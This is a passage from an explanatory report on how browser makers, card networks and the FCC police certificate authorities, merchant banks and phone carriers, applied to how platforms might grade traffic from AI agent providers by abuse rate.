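Letting governments decide which issuers browsers trust also has problems. European Union rules oblige browsers to recognise website certificates from issuers that governments have certified. Critics quoted in *OpenID for European Digital Identity* (2026) say that forcing browsers to accept issuers that fail the browsers' own security criteria will "negatively transform the website security ecosystem in a fundamental way". The DigiNotar case supports their concern, since the Dutch government vouched for the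 company's certificates and had to take that back within a week.

The second complaint is that large authorities get more time, and the dates bear it out to some extent.

| Authority | Main ground | Notice before new certificates stopped working | Existing certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Unreported break-in | None | Stopped working at once |
| Symantec, 2017–18 | Poor checks on applicants over years | Under 3 months | Stopped working 7 or 13 months after the announcement |
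| Entrust, 2024 | Pattern of poor compliance | Over 4 months | Worked until they expired |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, 2025 | Pattern of poor compliance | 2 months | Worked until they expired |
| eMudhra, October 2026 | Keys that anyone could work out | None | Stopped working at once |
| eMudhra, November 2026 | Unsatisfactory answers about other keys | Less than a month | Still worked in Chrome |

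Much of the difference in time reflects the danger, since attackers were using DigiNotar's certificates and could have used eMudhra's. Entrust and the two smaller authorities are a better comparison, because the grounds were nearly identical, yet Entrust got twice as long. Browser makers can reply that the time is for the websites, and a large authority has more of them. Symantec's size did not save its business, but it did mean that people kept relying for many months on certificates that browser makers had already judged unsafe.

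The websites have the strongest complaint, because they suffer for a supplier's faults. After the eMudhra block, Firefox users reported that two Indian government sites, one of them for registering small businesses, would not load. A customer group in the United States moved about 30,800 certificates to eMudhra's remaining root after the first block. InCommon, which supplies certificates to universities, then told its members that this root was no longer viable either and gave them until 16 November to switch to another authority, SSL.com. *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* (2026) infers that InCommon was that customer group, so American universities may have had to replace their certificates twice in a month.

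Veditz answered in 2011 that DigiNotar's failure put everyone on the web at risk, many times more people than its removal harmed. That justifies an abrupt block when criminals can forge certificates, but not when an authority is merely slow and careless. For those cases, the date-based cut-off has largely answered the objection. Browser makers also give up less by using it than they used to, because new certificates issued since March 2026 can last at most 200 days, so a removed authority's last certificates now expire in under seven months.

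Browser makers have occasionally limited an authority instead of removing it. In 2014 an Indian government body issued fraudulent certificates for Google and Yahoo domains. Google decided to keep accepting certificates from the Indian authority above it, but only for a handful of domains, according to Threatpost's *Google Constrains India CCA Root Cert*. Websites in those domains kept working.

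## How do card networks make banks police their merchants?

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard mostly charge a bank for the fraud and complaints that its merchants generate, though they can also expel it. The bank then decides whether to make a merchant improve, charge it more or drop it. Browser makers, by contrast, punish a careless certificate authority mainly by ceasing to trust it.

### The parties to a card payment

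When a customer buys a car seat on a shop's website, the shop sends her card details to its bank, called the acquiring bank. That bank passes them through the card network to the bank that issued her card. If her bank approves the payment, it sets the money aside and pays the shop's bank, usually within about a day.

In a dispute, the money moves in the opposite direction. If the customer says she never bought the seat, her bank refunds her and reclaims the money through the network from the shop's bank, which takes it from the shop. If the shop has disappeared, its bank bears the loss. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes how banks protect themselves. They commonly hold back 10 per cent of a risky merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days, because customers can dispute a payment months later. They also charge riskier merchants more. An ordinary shop might pay under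 2 per cent of each sale, and a high-risk online seller 10 per cent or more.

Networks penalise the merchant's bank because it chose the merchant, earns fees from it and can withhold the merchant's money. Without penalties, a bank could profit from a dishonest merchant as long as the merchant paid for its own disputes, while the customers' banks investigated the fraud and replaced the cards. The merchant's bank often outsources finding merchants or processing payments, but it stays liable for the payments.

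An AI agent's operator or model provider is like the merchant's bank, because both earn money from customers they can cut off. The agent's user is like the merchant, and the shop that receives the agent is like the customer's bank, which has to deal with the damage.

### Visa's monitoring programme

In 2025 Visa merged its separate schemes for fraud and disputes into the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP). Each month it calculates one ratio for every merchant's bank and every merchant, using payments made without the physical card, such as online purchases:

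VAMP ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled transactions

The formula uses the number of payments rather than their value, so a $5 fraud counts as much as a $500 one. A stolen-card purchase can also count twice, once when the customer's bank reports the fraud and again when the customer disputes the charge. The thresholds below come from Visa (2025), and the fees come from *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)* by the payment processor Checkout.com. Both apply in the United States, Canada, the European Union and the Asia-Pacific region, and only to a bank or merchant with at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in the month.

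| Who exceeds the threshold | Ratio | Fee per fraud report or dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant's bank, "above standard" | 0.5 to under 0.7 per cent | $4 |
| Merchant's bank, "excessive" | 0.7 per cent or more | $8, for merchants at 0.5 per cent or more |
| Merchant, "excessive" | 1.5 per cent or more (2.2 per cent until April 2026) | $8 |

Visa applies the merchant threshold only when the merchant's bank is below the thresholds for banks. It also waives the fees the first time it identifies a bank or merchant in any 12-month period.

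Suppose a shop in Ohio settles 120,000 online Visa payments in a month. Criminals make 700 of them with stolen cards, and each of these leads to both a fraud report and a dispute. Another 500 customers dispute their charges because the goods were faulty or never came. The shop then has 700 fraud reports and 1,200 disputes, a total of 1,900, or 1.58 per cent of its payments. That ratio was acceptable in March 2026 but has counted as excessive since April. At $8 each, the fees come to $15,200 for the month. Visa charges them to the shop's bank, which may pass them on to the shop, according to TabaPay's *The Next Phase of Visa's VAMP initiative*.

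The shop could also push the bank over its own threshold. Suppose the bank's other merchants settle 9.88 million payments in a month and generate 48,500 fraud reports and disputes, a ratio of 0.49 per cent. Adding the shop raises the bank's ratio to 0.504 per cent, just over the threshold. If Visa then charged $4 for each of the 50,400 reports and disputes, the bank would owe about $200,000 for the month, far more than it is likely to earn from the shop.

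A merchant can lower its ratio without becoming more honest. Visa leaves out disputes that the merchant settles early through certain refund services, so the Ohio shop could get below the threshold by refunding 150 unhappy customers that way. Those customers would get their money back, but McCoy and colleagues cite earlier research on sellers of fake antivirus software, who adjusted their refunds to keep disputes just under the level that would trigger action. The minimum count also spares small merchants, since a shop with 500 sales, all of them fraudulent, would not reach it.

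Visa has a separate limit for card testing, in which criminals try long runs of card numbers to find ones that work. A merchant exceeds the limit if it has 300,000 such attempts in a month and they make up at least 20 per cent of its payment requests. Declined attempts count too, so Visa can act against a merchant that lets criminals test cards even if few of the cards work.

### The list of terminated merchants

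A merchant that loses its account could apply to another bank. To prevent this, Visa runs a shared database, the Visa Merchant Screening Service, which shows a bank whether another bank has terminated an applicant and why. It also covers intermediaries, such as companies that accept card payments on behalf of many small sellers. Mastercard has a similar database, MATCH, which keeps entries for five years.

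The databases make it harder for merchants to escape a bad record, and they work because every bank has to ask for the same kinds of documents before it opens an account. A fraudster can still apply through a new company with someone else as its owner. One firm that arranged accounts for risky merchants around 2010 advertised "ready-made shell companies already incorporated, immediately available". Honest merchants can also end up in the databases. The bank that closed the account normally makes the entry, and the merchant may discover it only when the next bank turns it down.

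### Following spam to the banks

Email receivers tried to stop spam by filtering it. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) examined whether it would be easier to stop spammers from getting paid. The researchers collected almost a billion web links from spam over three months in 2010, visited the sites, and sorted those selling medicines, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software into 45 sales programmes. Each programme supplied the shops, handled the payments and paid spammers a commission for bringing in customers.

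The researchers then tried to buy something from each major programme, using a new prepaid Visa card for every order. Of 120 attempts, 76 were authorised, and the card issuer could tell them which bank had requested the money. Only 13 banks were involved, and three of them, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for over 95 per cent of the spam-advertised goods.

This concentration mattered because a bank is hard to replace. A single Russian company had registered almost 40 per cent of the domains advertised in the spam, but a spammer could buy a new domain elsewhere for under a dollar. Opening a new merchant account took days or weeks and required a bank willing to accept this kind of business. Over another four months of orders, Levchenko and colleagues saw many programmes change banks but found only one bank they hadn't already seen.

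The 95 per cent figure measures the volume of spam, not the value of sales, so it would give too much weight to a programme that sent a lot of unsuccessful spam. It also assumes that all the sites in a programme used the same bank, which the purchases supported with only two exceptions. The study used only Visa cards, so it did not show who handled Mastercard payments.

Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse certain online payments to banks the researchers had identified as serving spammers. They argued that a few test purchases would be enough to keep a list of these banks up to date, and that adding a new bank to the list would take less time than spammers needed to find one. They thought pressuring the foreign banks directly was less promising, partly because the sales might be legal in those countries.

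### What happened when brand owners complained

Card networks and brand owners soon tried something similar. McCoy and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, measured the results. In June 2011 Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk, increased its fines, and required banks that signed up new high-risk online merchants to have $100 million in equity capital. Under agreements the White House helped negotiate, a brand owner could buy from a counterfeit site and report it to the card network. The network would identify the merchant's bank and tell it to act or face a fine.

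McCoy and colleagues placed 429 successful orders over two years with 40 programmes selling medicines or pirated software, and saw payments go through 30 banks. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints, and in all but a handful of cases the merchant account disappeared within 30 days. Whenever an account went out of use, they checked what happened the next time they tried to buy from the same programme.

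| Next purchase from the programme | After no complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded through the same bank | 36 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Succeeded through a different bank | 45 per cent | 69 per cent |
| No purchase succeeded | 18 per cent | 21 per cent |

Complaints evidently pushed programmes out of their banks, and a programme that left often forfeited the money its bank was holding, which could exceed $1 million. But overall, complaints hardly changed the share of programmes that could no longer take payments at all. Among pirated-software programmes, no purchase succeeded after 6 of the 16 closures that followed a complaint, compared with 8 of the 44 that did not. Medicine sellers, however, were slightly less likely to stop taking payments after a closure that followed a complaint than after one that did not. The numbers are small and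 brand owners chose their targets, so the table is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would be.

The difference between the trades probably reflects how persistently the brand owners pursued them. One large software company complained about every programme it could find and then about each new account they opened, so any bank that took them on could expect trouble at once. Within weeks, a programme called OEMPay told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing until it found another. Someone on a Russian-language forum wrote that all the software programmes had closed. One pharmacy spammer also wrote that Visa was "burning us with napalm", but the complaints against pharmacies were less thorough.

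Sellers also learned to avoid complaints. Only a brand's owner could complain that a site was infringing it, so two software programmes stopped selling the complaining company's products but kept selling everyone else's, and their banks kept the accounts open. Some pharmacies telephoned new customers or demanded identity documents to catch undercover buyers, which lost them many real sales. Other sellers disguised their business. One software programme took payments through the account of a Spanish car-hire company. Pharmacies also used the wrong merchant codes, which are attached to each card payment to show the type of business. Almost 90 per cent of the pharmacy payments had the right code in 2010, but by mid-2012, after Visa had tightened its rules, nearly 70 per cent had a wrong one, such as the code for a grocery shop.

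In *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, Park (2016) similarly concluded that interfering with payments to services that knock websites offline for a fee limited what those services could do and made accepting money riskier.

### The removal of adult games in 2025

Card networks also make banks police merchants whose business is legal. Visa (2023) classes some lawful types of business as "High Integrity Risk" because, without proper controls, they are more likely to process payments for something illegal. Banks must make extra checks on these merchants, in three tiers according to risk. Mastercard's rules go further and forbid payments that Mastercard, in its sole discretion, decides could damage its reputation.

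In July 2025, Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexualisation of women and girls, published an open letter to executives at Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment companies. The group asked them to stop processing payments for platforms that sold games depicting rape, incest and child sexual abuse, and named the online games shops Steam and itch.io. It said it had complained to Steam for months without an answer.

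Within days Valve, the company that runs Steam, banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks, and removed many adult games. On 24 July itch.io hid all its adult games from search, including games that nobody had complained about. It said it had to act quickly to keep taking payments, and a week later it began to restore the free games. Stripe, one of its payment processors, had told it that Stripe's banking partners would not allow sexually explicit content.

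Many players and developers blamed the card networks. Mastercard replied on 1 August that it had not evaluated any game or required any restriction, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Visa said that it did not make moral judgments about legal purchases. Valve disputed Mastercard's account, saying that Mastercard had refused to talk to it directly and that payment processors, citing Mastercard's rule about brand damage, had rejected Valve's policy of selling any legal game.

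Both accounts could be true. A network can get a game removed without naming it if its rule is vague and the banks pay the fines. A processor earns little from a few controversial games and could lose its bank over them, so it has good reason to interpret the rule broadly. The shop then has good reason to interpret the processor's warning even more broadly. The developer cannot appeal to Mastercard, which says it did not make the decision.

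The arguments in Collective Shout's defence, that payment companies are free to choose their business and that some of the games were probably illegal in some countries, may justify removing those games but do not explain why itch.io hid all the others. VAMP is much less likely to cause this kind of overreaction, because a merchant can calculate its own ratio and knows what will lower it. Platforms that penalised AI providers for vaguely defined "harmful" agents could expect the providers to overreact as itch.io did.

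### What the networks require of AI agents

The card networks now also admit AI agents as buyers. Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare, in October 2025 (Visa, 2025). Approved agents sign their requests, much as under Web Bot Auth, so that shops can recognise "Visa-approved AI agents" (Visa, *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*). The protocol can also link the agent to a customer the shop already knows and tie the signature to the payment details.

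To pay with Visa cards under this scheme, a company has to join Visa Intelligent Commerce. According to Visa's developer documentation, the company must test its software, obtain certification, enter its agent in a registry and receive approval at each stage. It must also set up passkeys that tie the card to the customer's device. The agent pays with a token, a substitute card number that Visa can restrict or cancel.

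An "agent enabler" can register several agent companies and make the calls to Visa on their behalf, so Visa does not have to deal with each company itself. The smaller companies then have no identifier of their own for requesting tokens, and a shop relies on Visa's judgement of the enabler and the enabler's judgement of the agent company.

Mastercard's equivalent, Agent Pay, also requires agents to register before they can start a payment, as PPC Land's *Mastercard bets future payments run through AI agents instead of people* explains. A token identifies the agent that made each purchase. According to Mastercard's *Agentic commerce framework*, the shop can also receive a record of what the customer wanted, including spending limits and how long the permission lasts, which may help settle a dispute. In June 2026 Mastercard extended the scheme to payments between machines, with limits that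 software enforces.

Registration does not make the agent's provider pay when something goes wrong. *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), by Chargeflow, which sells dispute services to shops, explains who usually bears the loss.

| Disputed purchase | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|
| An agent enters card details at an ordinary checkout, and the customer denies authorising it | The shop |
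| A registered agent pays with a token after the customer has authenticated, and the customer denies authorising it | The customer's bank |
| The customer accepts that the agent acted for her but disputes the result | The shop, unless it can show that the order matched her instructions |

Visa's rules complicate the last case. They have included requirements for agents since April 2026, and the October edition makes the cardholder responsible for a registered agent provider's actions as if they were her own. It does not specify how banks should apply this rule when she disputes a charge. TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this* gives the example of an agent that books a flight on the right route and under budget, but with a one-hour connection in which the traveller must clear customs and check her bags in again. The agent followed every instruction, but the ticket is useless.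 American Express has promised to protect eligible cardholders from mistakes by registered agents. Mastercard's public rules did not mention agents as of spring 2026, according to *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* by the law firm FBT Gibbons.

### Whether the networks examine abuse controls

The networks examine some of a provider's abuse controls, mainly those that protect the cardholder. Visa requires identity checks before an agent stores a card, and the agent must have the customer's consent and buy only what meets the customer's criteria. The identity checks should help shops by making it harder to load a stolen card into a registered agent.

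The published requirements don't cover how a provider monitors its users for other kinds of misuse, such as false accounts or spam, or whether it answers complaints from shops and bans the people responsible. For company details, Visa's onboarding form requires a legal name, website, location, contact email, and a tax number or similar identifier. The documentation also mentions "compliance and security requirements" without listing them. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that Visa vets agents for trust and reliability, so Visa may ask for more in private. Banks can't assume that someone else has done the checking. FBT Gibbons points out that AI companies are generally exempt from the rules that require banks to validate their own models, and advises banks to demand audit rights in their contracts.

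Visa can disqualify an agent provider, but it has published neither a fraud ratio that would trigger disqualification nor a fee for each disputed purchase. Disputes over agents' purchases count towards the ratios of the shop and its bank. Suppose 20,000 of the Ohio shop's 120,000 payments came from one provider's agents, and those payments produced 900 of the shop's 1,900 fraud reports and disputes. The provider would owe Visa nothing under the published rules, and the shop's bank would still face the $15,200 in fees. If the shop refused that provider's agents, its ratio would fall to 1 per cent.

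## What happened when phone companies had to refuse calls from lax carriers?

Email receivers, browser makers and card networks set their own terms for dealing with other companies. American phone companies have less choice, because federal rules require them to refuse calls from any carrier that is missing from a public register. The same rules make carriers sign the calls they put on the network. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the phone system, has removed more than 1,400 filings from the register since January 2025. Americans still receive about 4 billion robocalls a month. (Robocalls are automated or recorded calls, and some of them, such as appointment reminders, are welcome.)

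### Signatures and their three levels

A caller can make a false number appear on the recipient's screen, which lets a fraudster pose as a bank. In 2019 Congress passed the TRACED Act, which required the FCC to make carriers adopt a signature scheme called STIR/SHAKEN on their internet-based networks by June 2021.

The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) explains how call authentication works. The carrier that puts a call onto the network records the calling number and a level, A, B or C, for how much it knows about the caller. It signs this record and sends it with the call. The carrier that delivers the call checks the signature and can use the result to decide whether to block the call or label it as spam.

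| Level | What the signing carrier claims |
|---|---|
| A (full) | It knows the customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number |
| B (partial) | It knows the customer but has not verified the right to the number |
| C (gateway) | It has no relationship with the caller, for example because the call came from abroad |

Web Bot Auth lets any operator with a domain sign its agents' requests, but a carrier can sign calls only after getting a token under the rules of an industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA). The conditions are mostly paperwork: a revenue form, a company number and an entry in the FCC's register.

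Even a truthful A-level attestation shows only that the caller has a right to the number. A fraudster can qualify for one by renting a number under his own name from the carrier that places his calls. In December 2025 the FCC (2025) complained that robocallers were exploiting internet phone companies' access to numbers to get around the signing rules.

### The register and the duty to refuse

The FCC opened the register, called the Robocall Mitigation Database, in April 2021. Each carrier states how far it has adopted signing and uploads a plan for keeping illegal calls off its network. According to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), the plan must cover how the carrier checks its customers, how it vets the carriers that send it traffic, and what software it uses to spot illegal calls.

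A carrier may accept calls directly from another carrier only if that carrier's filing is in the Database, except for calls to 911. For example, Carrier X passes calls to Carrier Y, which passes them to Carrier Z. If the FCC removes X from the Database, Y must stop accepting X's calls. Z has to check only Y. Because the rule applies to every carrier, one that refuses calls to comply can lose that business only to a competitor that breaks the law. In April 2026 the FCC proposed to fine Voxbeam for carrying traffic from an unlisted foreign carrier.

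Carriers also have to help with tracebacks. When someone reports an illegal call, an industry group asks the carrier that delivered it which carrier passed it the call, then repeats the question with each earlier carrier back to the source. Each carrier must answer within 24 hours (Keith, 2026, *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*).

### The removals

The FCC removed few carriers at first. In December 2024 it challenged more than 2,000 filings at once, and the following August it removed most of them in two batches. The first batch was 185 carriers that, according to the FCC (2025), had kept deficient filings after repeated warnings and had apparently either taken part in illegal robocall campaigns or failed to help investigate them. On 25 August the FCC removed 1,203 more for missing information and gave other carriers two business days to stop taking their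 calls. The two batches made up about 13.7 per cent of all filings, according to TransNexus' *FCC removes over 1,200 more deficient RMDs* (2025).

The removals since then have been much smaller and have more often concerned conduct. In October 2026 the FCC ordered providers to block Digital Solutions, which had failed to deal with suspected illegal calls or correct its filing (Keith, 2026, *FCC Orders Providers to Block Digital Solutions Over Robocall Violations*). It also barred Mexico IP Phone for using deceptive methods (D'Attaray, 2026, *FCC Bans Mexico IP Phone after Robocall Violations*). The FCC had earlier accused Mexico IP Phone of submitting a falsified authorisation when it applied for phone numbers.

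| Date | Carriers cut off | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August 2025 | 185 | Deficient filings after repeated warnings |
| 25 August 2025 | 1,203 | Filings without required information |
| Later in 2025 | 12 | Ignored tracebacks |
| March 2026 | Belthrough | Ignored a notice about suspected illegal calls |
| June 2026 | SK Teleco | Poor answers to 16 tracebacks and none to an FCC order |
| October 2026 | Digital Solutions, Mexico IP Phone | Suspected illegal calls and an uncorrected filing; deception |
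| 13 November 2026 | 8 | Ignored tracebacks |

The FCC also provisionally reinstated 35 carriers in March 2026, on condition that they fix their filings. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that on 19 November the FCC voted to deny several Chinese telecom firms direct access to American phone numbers, citing espionage as well as scam calls.

Removing a company for bad conduct is slow. The FCC wrote to Digital Solutions about its filing on 2 April 2026 and ordered other carriers to block it six months later. Other carriers were free to stop dealing with a suspect company in the meantime, but they often didn't. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, told the FCC that carriers had kept carrying scam calls from SK Teleco after tracebacks repeatedly showed them that it was a source. The rules already required carriers to take "reasonable and effective steps" against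 high volumes of illegal traffic from their neighbours, but did not specify the steps. Many carriers seem to have treated a listing in the Database as good enough.

### Robocall volumes before and after

The best-known robocall count comes from YouMail, which sells a call-blocking app and estimates the total from calls to its own users (Enterprise Security Tech, 2026). It estimated about 58 billion robocalls in 2019 and 46 billion in 2020, when the pandemic closed many call centres. Since then the annual total has stayed between about 50 and 55 billion, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*. It was 52.8 billion in 2024 and 52.5 billion in 2025. These totals are lower than before the scheme if the baseline is 2019, but higher if it is 2020.

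The mass removals may not have done better. Americans received just under 3.8 billion robocalls in October 2025, nearly 24 per cent fewer than a year earlier, but the fall had begun after a peak in April, four months before the first batch of removals, according to Telecompetitor's *Another monthly drop in robocalls* (2025). By July 2026 the monthly figure was back to 4.35 billion, almost the same as in July 2025, according to ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026).

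The removals may also have missed most of the carriers that mattered. STI-GA (2026) compared its list of carriers allowed to sign calls with the 2,000 or so that the FCC had challenged, and found only 52 possible matches. Some of the other challenged carriers may have had another company sign their calls, which the rules then allowed, but many were probably small or dormant.

YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) reports 48.7 billion robocalls in the 12 months to June 2026, the lowest 12-month total since November 2022. The rebound seems to consist mainly of calls that people want. About 55 per cent of the robocalls in October 2025, roughly 2.1 billion, were unwanted, and telemarketing and suspected scams also came to 2.1 billion in July 2026. If the two reports use the same categories, unwanted calls stayed near their low while the total rose.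 Because the law applied to the whole country at once, there is no comparison group to show how much of the improvement is due to the FCC.

### Abusive calls with valid signatures

In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received robocalls in an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice. Lingo Telecom put 3,978 of these calls onto the network with a false caller ID number and gave each one an A-level attestation. It relied on its customer's own assurance that the customer was entitled to use the number.

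Companies and trade groups have given the FCC figures that suggest Lingo was not unusual. Numeracle, which sells caller verification, reported that 48 per cent of illegal calls had an A. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that falsely displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B. Transaction Network Services (TNS), which analyses calls for carriers, looked at calls from invalid numbers, which can hardly deserve an A. Some of the largest carriers had given an A to about 8 per cent of these calls, while smaller carriers had given one to 57 per cent. These organisations sell call screening or want stricter rules, so they have some interest in reporting alarming figures, but they used different data and found the same problem.

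A call's attestation level still gives some indication of whether it is a robocall. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), based on calls that hundreds of carriers received, reports that robocalls made up 1.6 per cent of calls with an A, 3.8 per cent of those with a B and 7.8 per cent of those with a C. But A is by far the most common level, so on these figures about two-fifths of signed robocalls had an A. The ten signers with the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 71 per cent of their calls. A carrier that accepted every call with an A would therefore let in much of the abuse, and the worst signers would benefit most.

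A carrier also cannot simply refuse unsigned calls, because only 54.8 per cent of calls arrived with a signature in August 2026, the highest share TransNexus had recorded. Older parts of the phone network cannot carry signatures. According to TNS (2026), 85 per cent of traffic between the largest carriers was signed in 2025, but only 17.5 per cent of traffic between smaller ones.

STI-GA can revoke the token of a carrier that signs falsely, but it has hardly used this power. In 2025 it cancelled the tokens of 99 carriers for unpaid fees and 99 for missing revenue data. Seven more lost theirs after the FCC deleted their filings. As of May 2026, STI-GA had never permanently revoked a token on its own initiative for false signing. It told the FCC that the carriers it had challenged had corrected their practices.

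### Empty plans and new names

The 1,400 removed filings are a minimum count of the bad ones, and many were very bad. One carrier uploaded a tax document instead of a plan, and a dozen others sent unrelated documents. Global UC, removed in 2022, had filed general technical background. Chase Tech's filing contained the personal details of someone with no connection to the company. FCC staff also suspect that some carriers upload files that software cannot read in order to make checks harder.

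Anyone who reads the filings can see those faults. A well-written plan that nobody follows is much harder to catch, and no one knows how many of the remaining filings describe such plans. The 12 carriers removed later in 2025 had all promised in their filings to answer tracebacks. The FCC learned that the promise was false when requests went unanswered, and reading the filings more closely would not have revealed it. An AI provider's published misuse policy deserves about as much weight as those filings until a platform has sent the provider some complaints and seen how it responds.

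The Database has also refilled since the removals of August 2025. Judging by TransNexus' percentage, it held about 10,100 filings before them, and by July 2026 it held more than 11,000. Part of the growth is legitimate, since some carriers corrected their filings and the FCC reminded mobile brands that resell other companies' service that they must file too. But the FCC believes some of the new filings belong to people it has already caught.

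A removed carrier may not file again without the consent of two FCC bureaus, but the people behind it can set up another company. In 2023 the FCC found that One Owl Telecom shared staff, internet addresses and customers with two companies to which the FCC had already sent cease-and-desist letters. STI-GA found that some removed carriers were still listed under the name of an owner or affiliate, though this can be innocent in an industry with many mergers. The FCC also suspects that some people file for companies that do not yet operate so that a removed carrier can resume calling under a name already on the register.

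Filing has been free, and a planned $100 annual fee would hardly deter a fraudster. In July 2026 the FCC asked for comments on barring individuals as well as companies, and on requiring a bank's letter of credit, which would make it more expensive to file again under a new name. It also asked how to avoid penalizing honest carriers that share an office or a supplier with a removed one.

### Why the FCC wants to strengthen the scheme

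The FCC's first reason is that a signature identifies the signer even when the attestation level is false. Lingo's signatures, for example, still identified Lingo even though they were wrong about the caller. STI-GA says this makes tracebacks faster. That is plausible, but neither STI-GA nor the FCC has published a figure for the time saved, and in July 2026 the FCC was still asking how long a typical traceback takes. Carriers' software also uses signatures to block and label calls.

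Through the Database, the FCC can impose a penalty that takes effect within days once it has finished its warnings. Filing a false plan is also an offence in itself, with a base fine of $10,000. A carrier that files a nonsensical plan can therefore lose access to the network before anyone has proved that it carried a particular scam.

Judging carriers is also far more manageable than judging callers. The United States had about 471 million retail phone connections in 2024 but fewer than 11,000 listed carriers in April 2026. ZipDX, a conferencing company that tracks robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80 per cent of the illegal calls it had analysed. The same may apply to AI agents, since a platform will deal with far fewer operators than users.

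In May 2026 the FCC proposed that carriers do more than look each other up in the Database. They would have to verify the owners, address and record of any carrier that sends them calls, monitor its traffic, and refuse its calls if it is a likely source of illegal ones, even if it is still listed. STI-GA would have to vet applicants for tokens in a similar way. But carriers earn money from the traffic they would be judging. Numeracle said the carriers where calls begin are paid for "traffic volume, not traffic integrity". To counter this, the FCC proposed a base fine of $2,500 for each call that results from a failure to vet.

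## How should a platform grade traffic from a provider it does not trust?

A phone company that relies only on the FCC's register has two ways to treat a carrier, depending on whether the carrier is listed. A platform can be more selective because it controls everything a visitor can do on its site. It can grade a provider's traffic by limiting what the provider's agents may do in proportion to the risk. To do that, it first has to work out how much abuse it can tolerate.

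### The break-even rate

Suppose an honest session earns a shop b dollars on average and an abusive one costs it L dollars. If a share p of a provider's sessions are abusive, the average session is worth

(1 − p) × b − p × L

This stays above zero as long as p is less than b ÷ (b + L). Above that rate, the shop loses money on the provider's traffic and should refuse it.

Most sessions end without an order, so let b be $0.50. Let L be $60, to cover the lost goods, the dispute fee and the staff time when someone pays with a stolen card. The limit is 0.50 ÷ 60.50, or about 83 abusive sessions per 10,000. Some actions can do more damage. A thief whose agent changes the email address and password on a customer's account can spend her store credit and charge her saved cards. If that costs the shop $2,000 on average, the limit falls to about 2.5 per 10,000.

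In the earlier invented example, provider A sent 2 abusive sessions per 10,000 and provider B sent 12. Suppose B's rate has since risen to 40. The table shows what the shop would gain or lose per 10,000 sessions.

| | Browsing and buying (limit 83) | Changing account details (limit 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Provider A, 2 abusive sessions | Gains $4,879 | Gains $999 |
| Provider B, 40 abusive sessions | Gains $2,580 | Loses $75,020 |

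The shop should let provider B's agents browse and buy but not change account details. B's traffic is 20 times as abusive as A's, but the shop still makes money on most of it.

The table assumes that a provider's abuse rate is the same for every action, which is unlikely. Thieves target the account page, so the share of abusive sessions there is probably well above the provider's average. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes keeping a separate record for each type of work. In its example, an agent that has done 500 debugging tasks, 92 per cent successfully, gets no credit for them when a client needs a security audit. The paper does not test the framework, but a shop can easily apply the idea by counting abuse separately for reading pages, placing orders and changing accounts.

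The calculation also covers only the shop's own money. A stolen card takes up the cardholder's time and costs her bank money. If the shop counts another $60 for those losses, the limit for ordinary sessions falls from 83 to about 41 per 10,000, and B barely passes. But honest customers also benefit, or they wouldn't use agents. If each honest session is worth $0.50 to the customer, counting that as well brings the limit back to 83. A platform will refuse too much traffic if it counts the harm to outsiders but not the benefit to users, and too little if it does the reverse.

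The sum also assumes that a refused visitor does not come back. Some honest customers will return and place the order themselves, so refusing their agents costs the shop less than b. Refusing fraudsters also saves less than L, because some of them will return through another provider.

### Providers with no record

A new provider has no measured abuse rate to compare with these limits. By the rule of thumb used earlier, if it sends n sessions and none is abusive, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. The probability that a provider with an abuse rate of p sends n sessions without any abuse is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3 ÷ n. A shop that wants 95 per cent confidence therefore needs about 360 clean sessions to show that a provider is below the limit of 83 per 10,000, and about 12,000 for the limit of 2.5 per 10,000.

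The stricter test is hard to pass. Provider A, with 2 abusive sessions per 10,000, would average 2.4 in 12,000 and have none only about 9 per cent of the time. Showing with the same confidence that its rate is below 2.5 per 10,000 would take roughly 280,000 sessions. Provider A sends two million a month, but a start-up that sends 50 a day would need about 15 years. In practice, a clean record will not be enough to unlock the most sensitive actions for small providers, so a platform that wants to allow them these actions has to protect itself in another way.

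Trusting newcomers until they misbehave, though kinder, fails when anyone can freely take a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001) explain why in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. In their model, strangers repeatedly meet in random pairs, and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. A player gains more by cheating in any single meeting, but everyone can look up the history of any name. If players cannot change names, full cooperation is stable, because whoever meets a cheat next will punish him. If players can change names freely, the cheat returns as a newcomer and the others welcome him.

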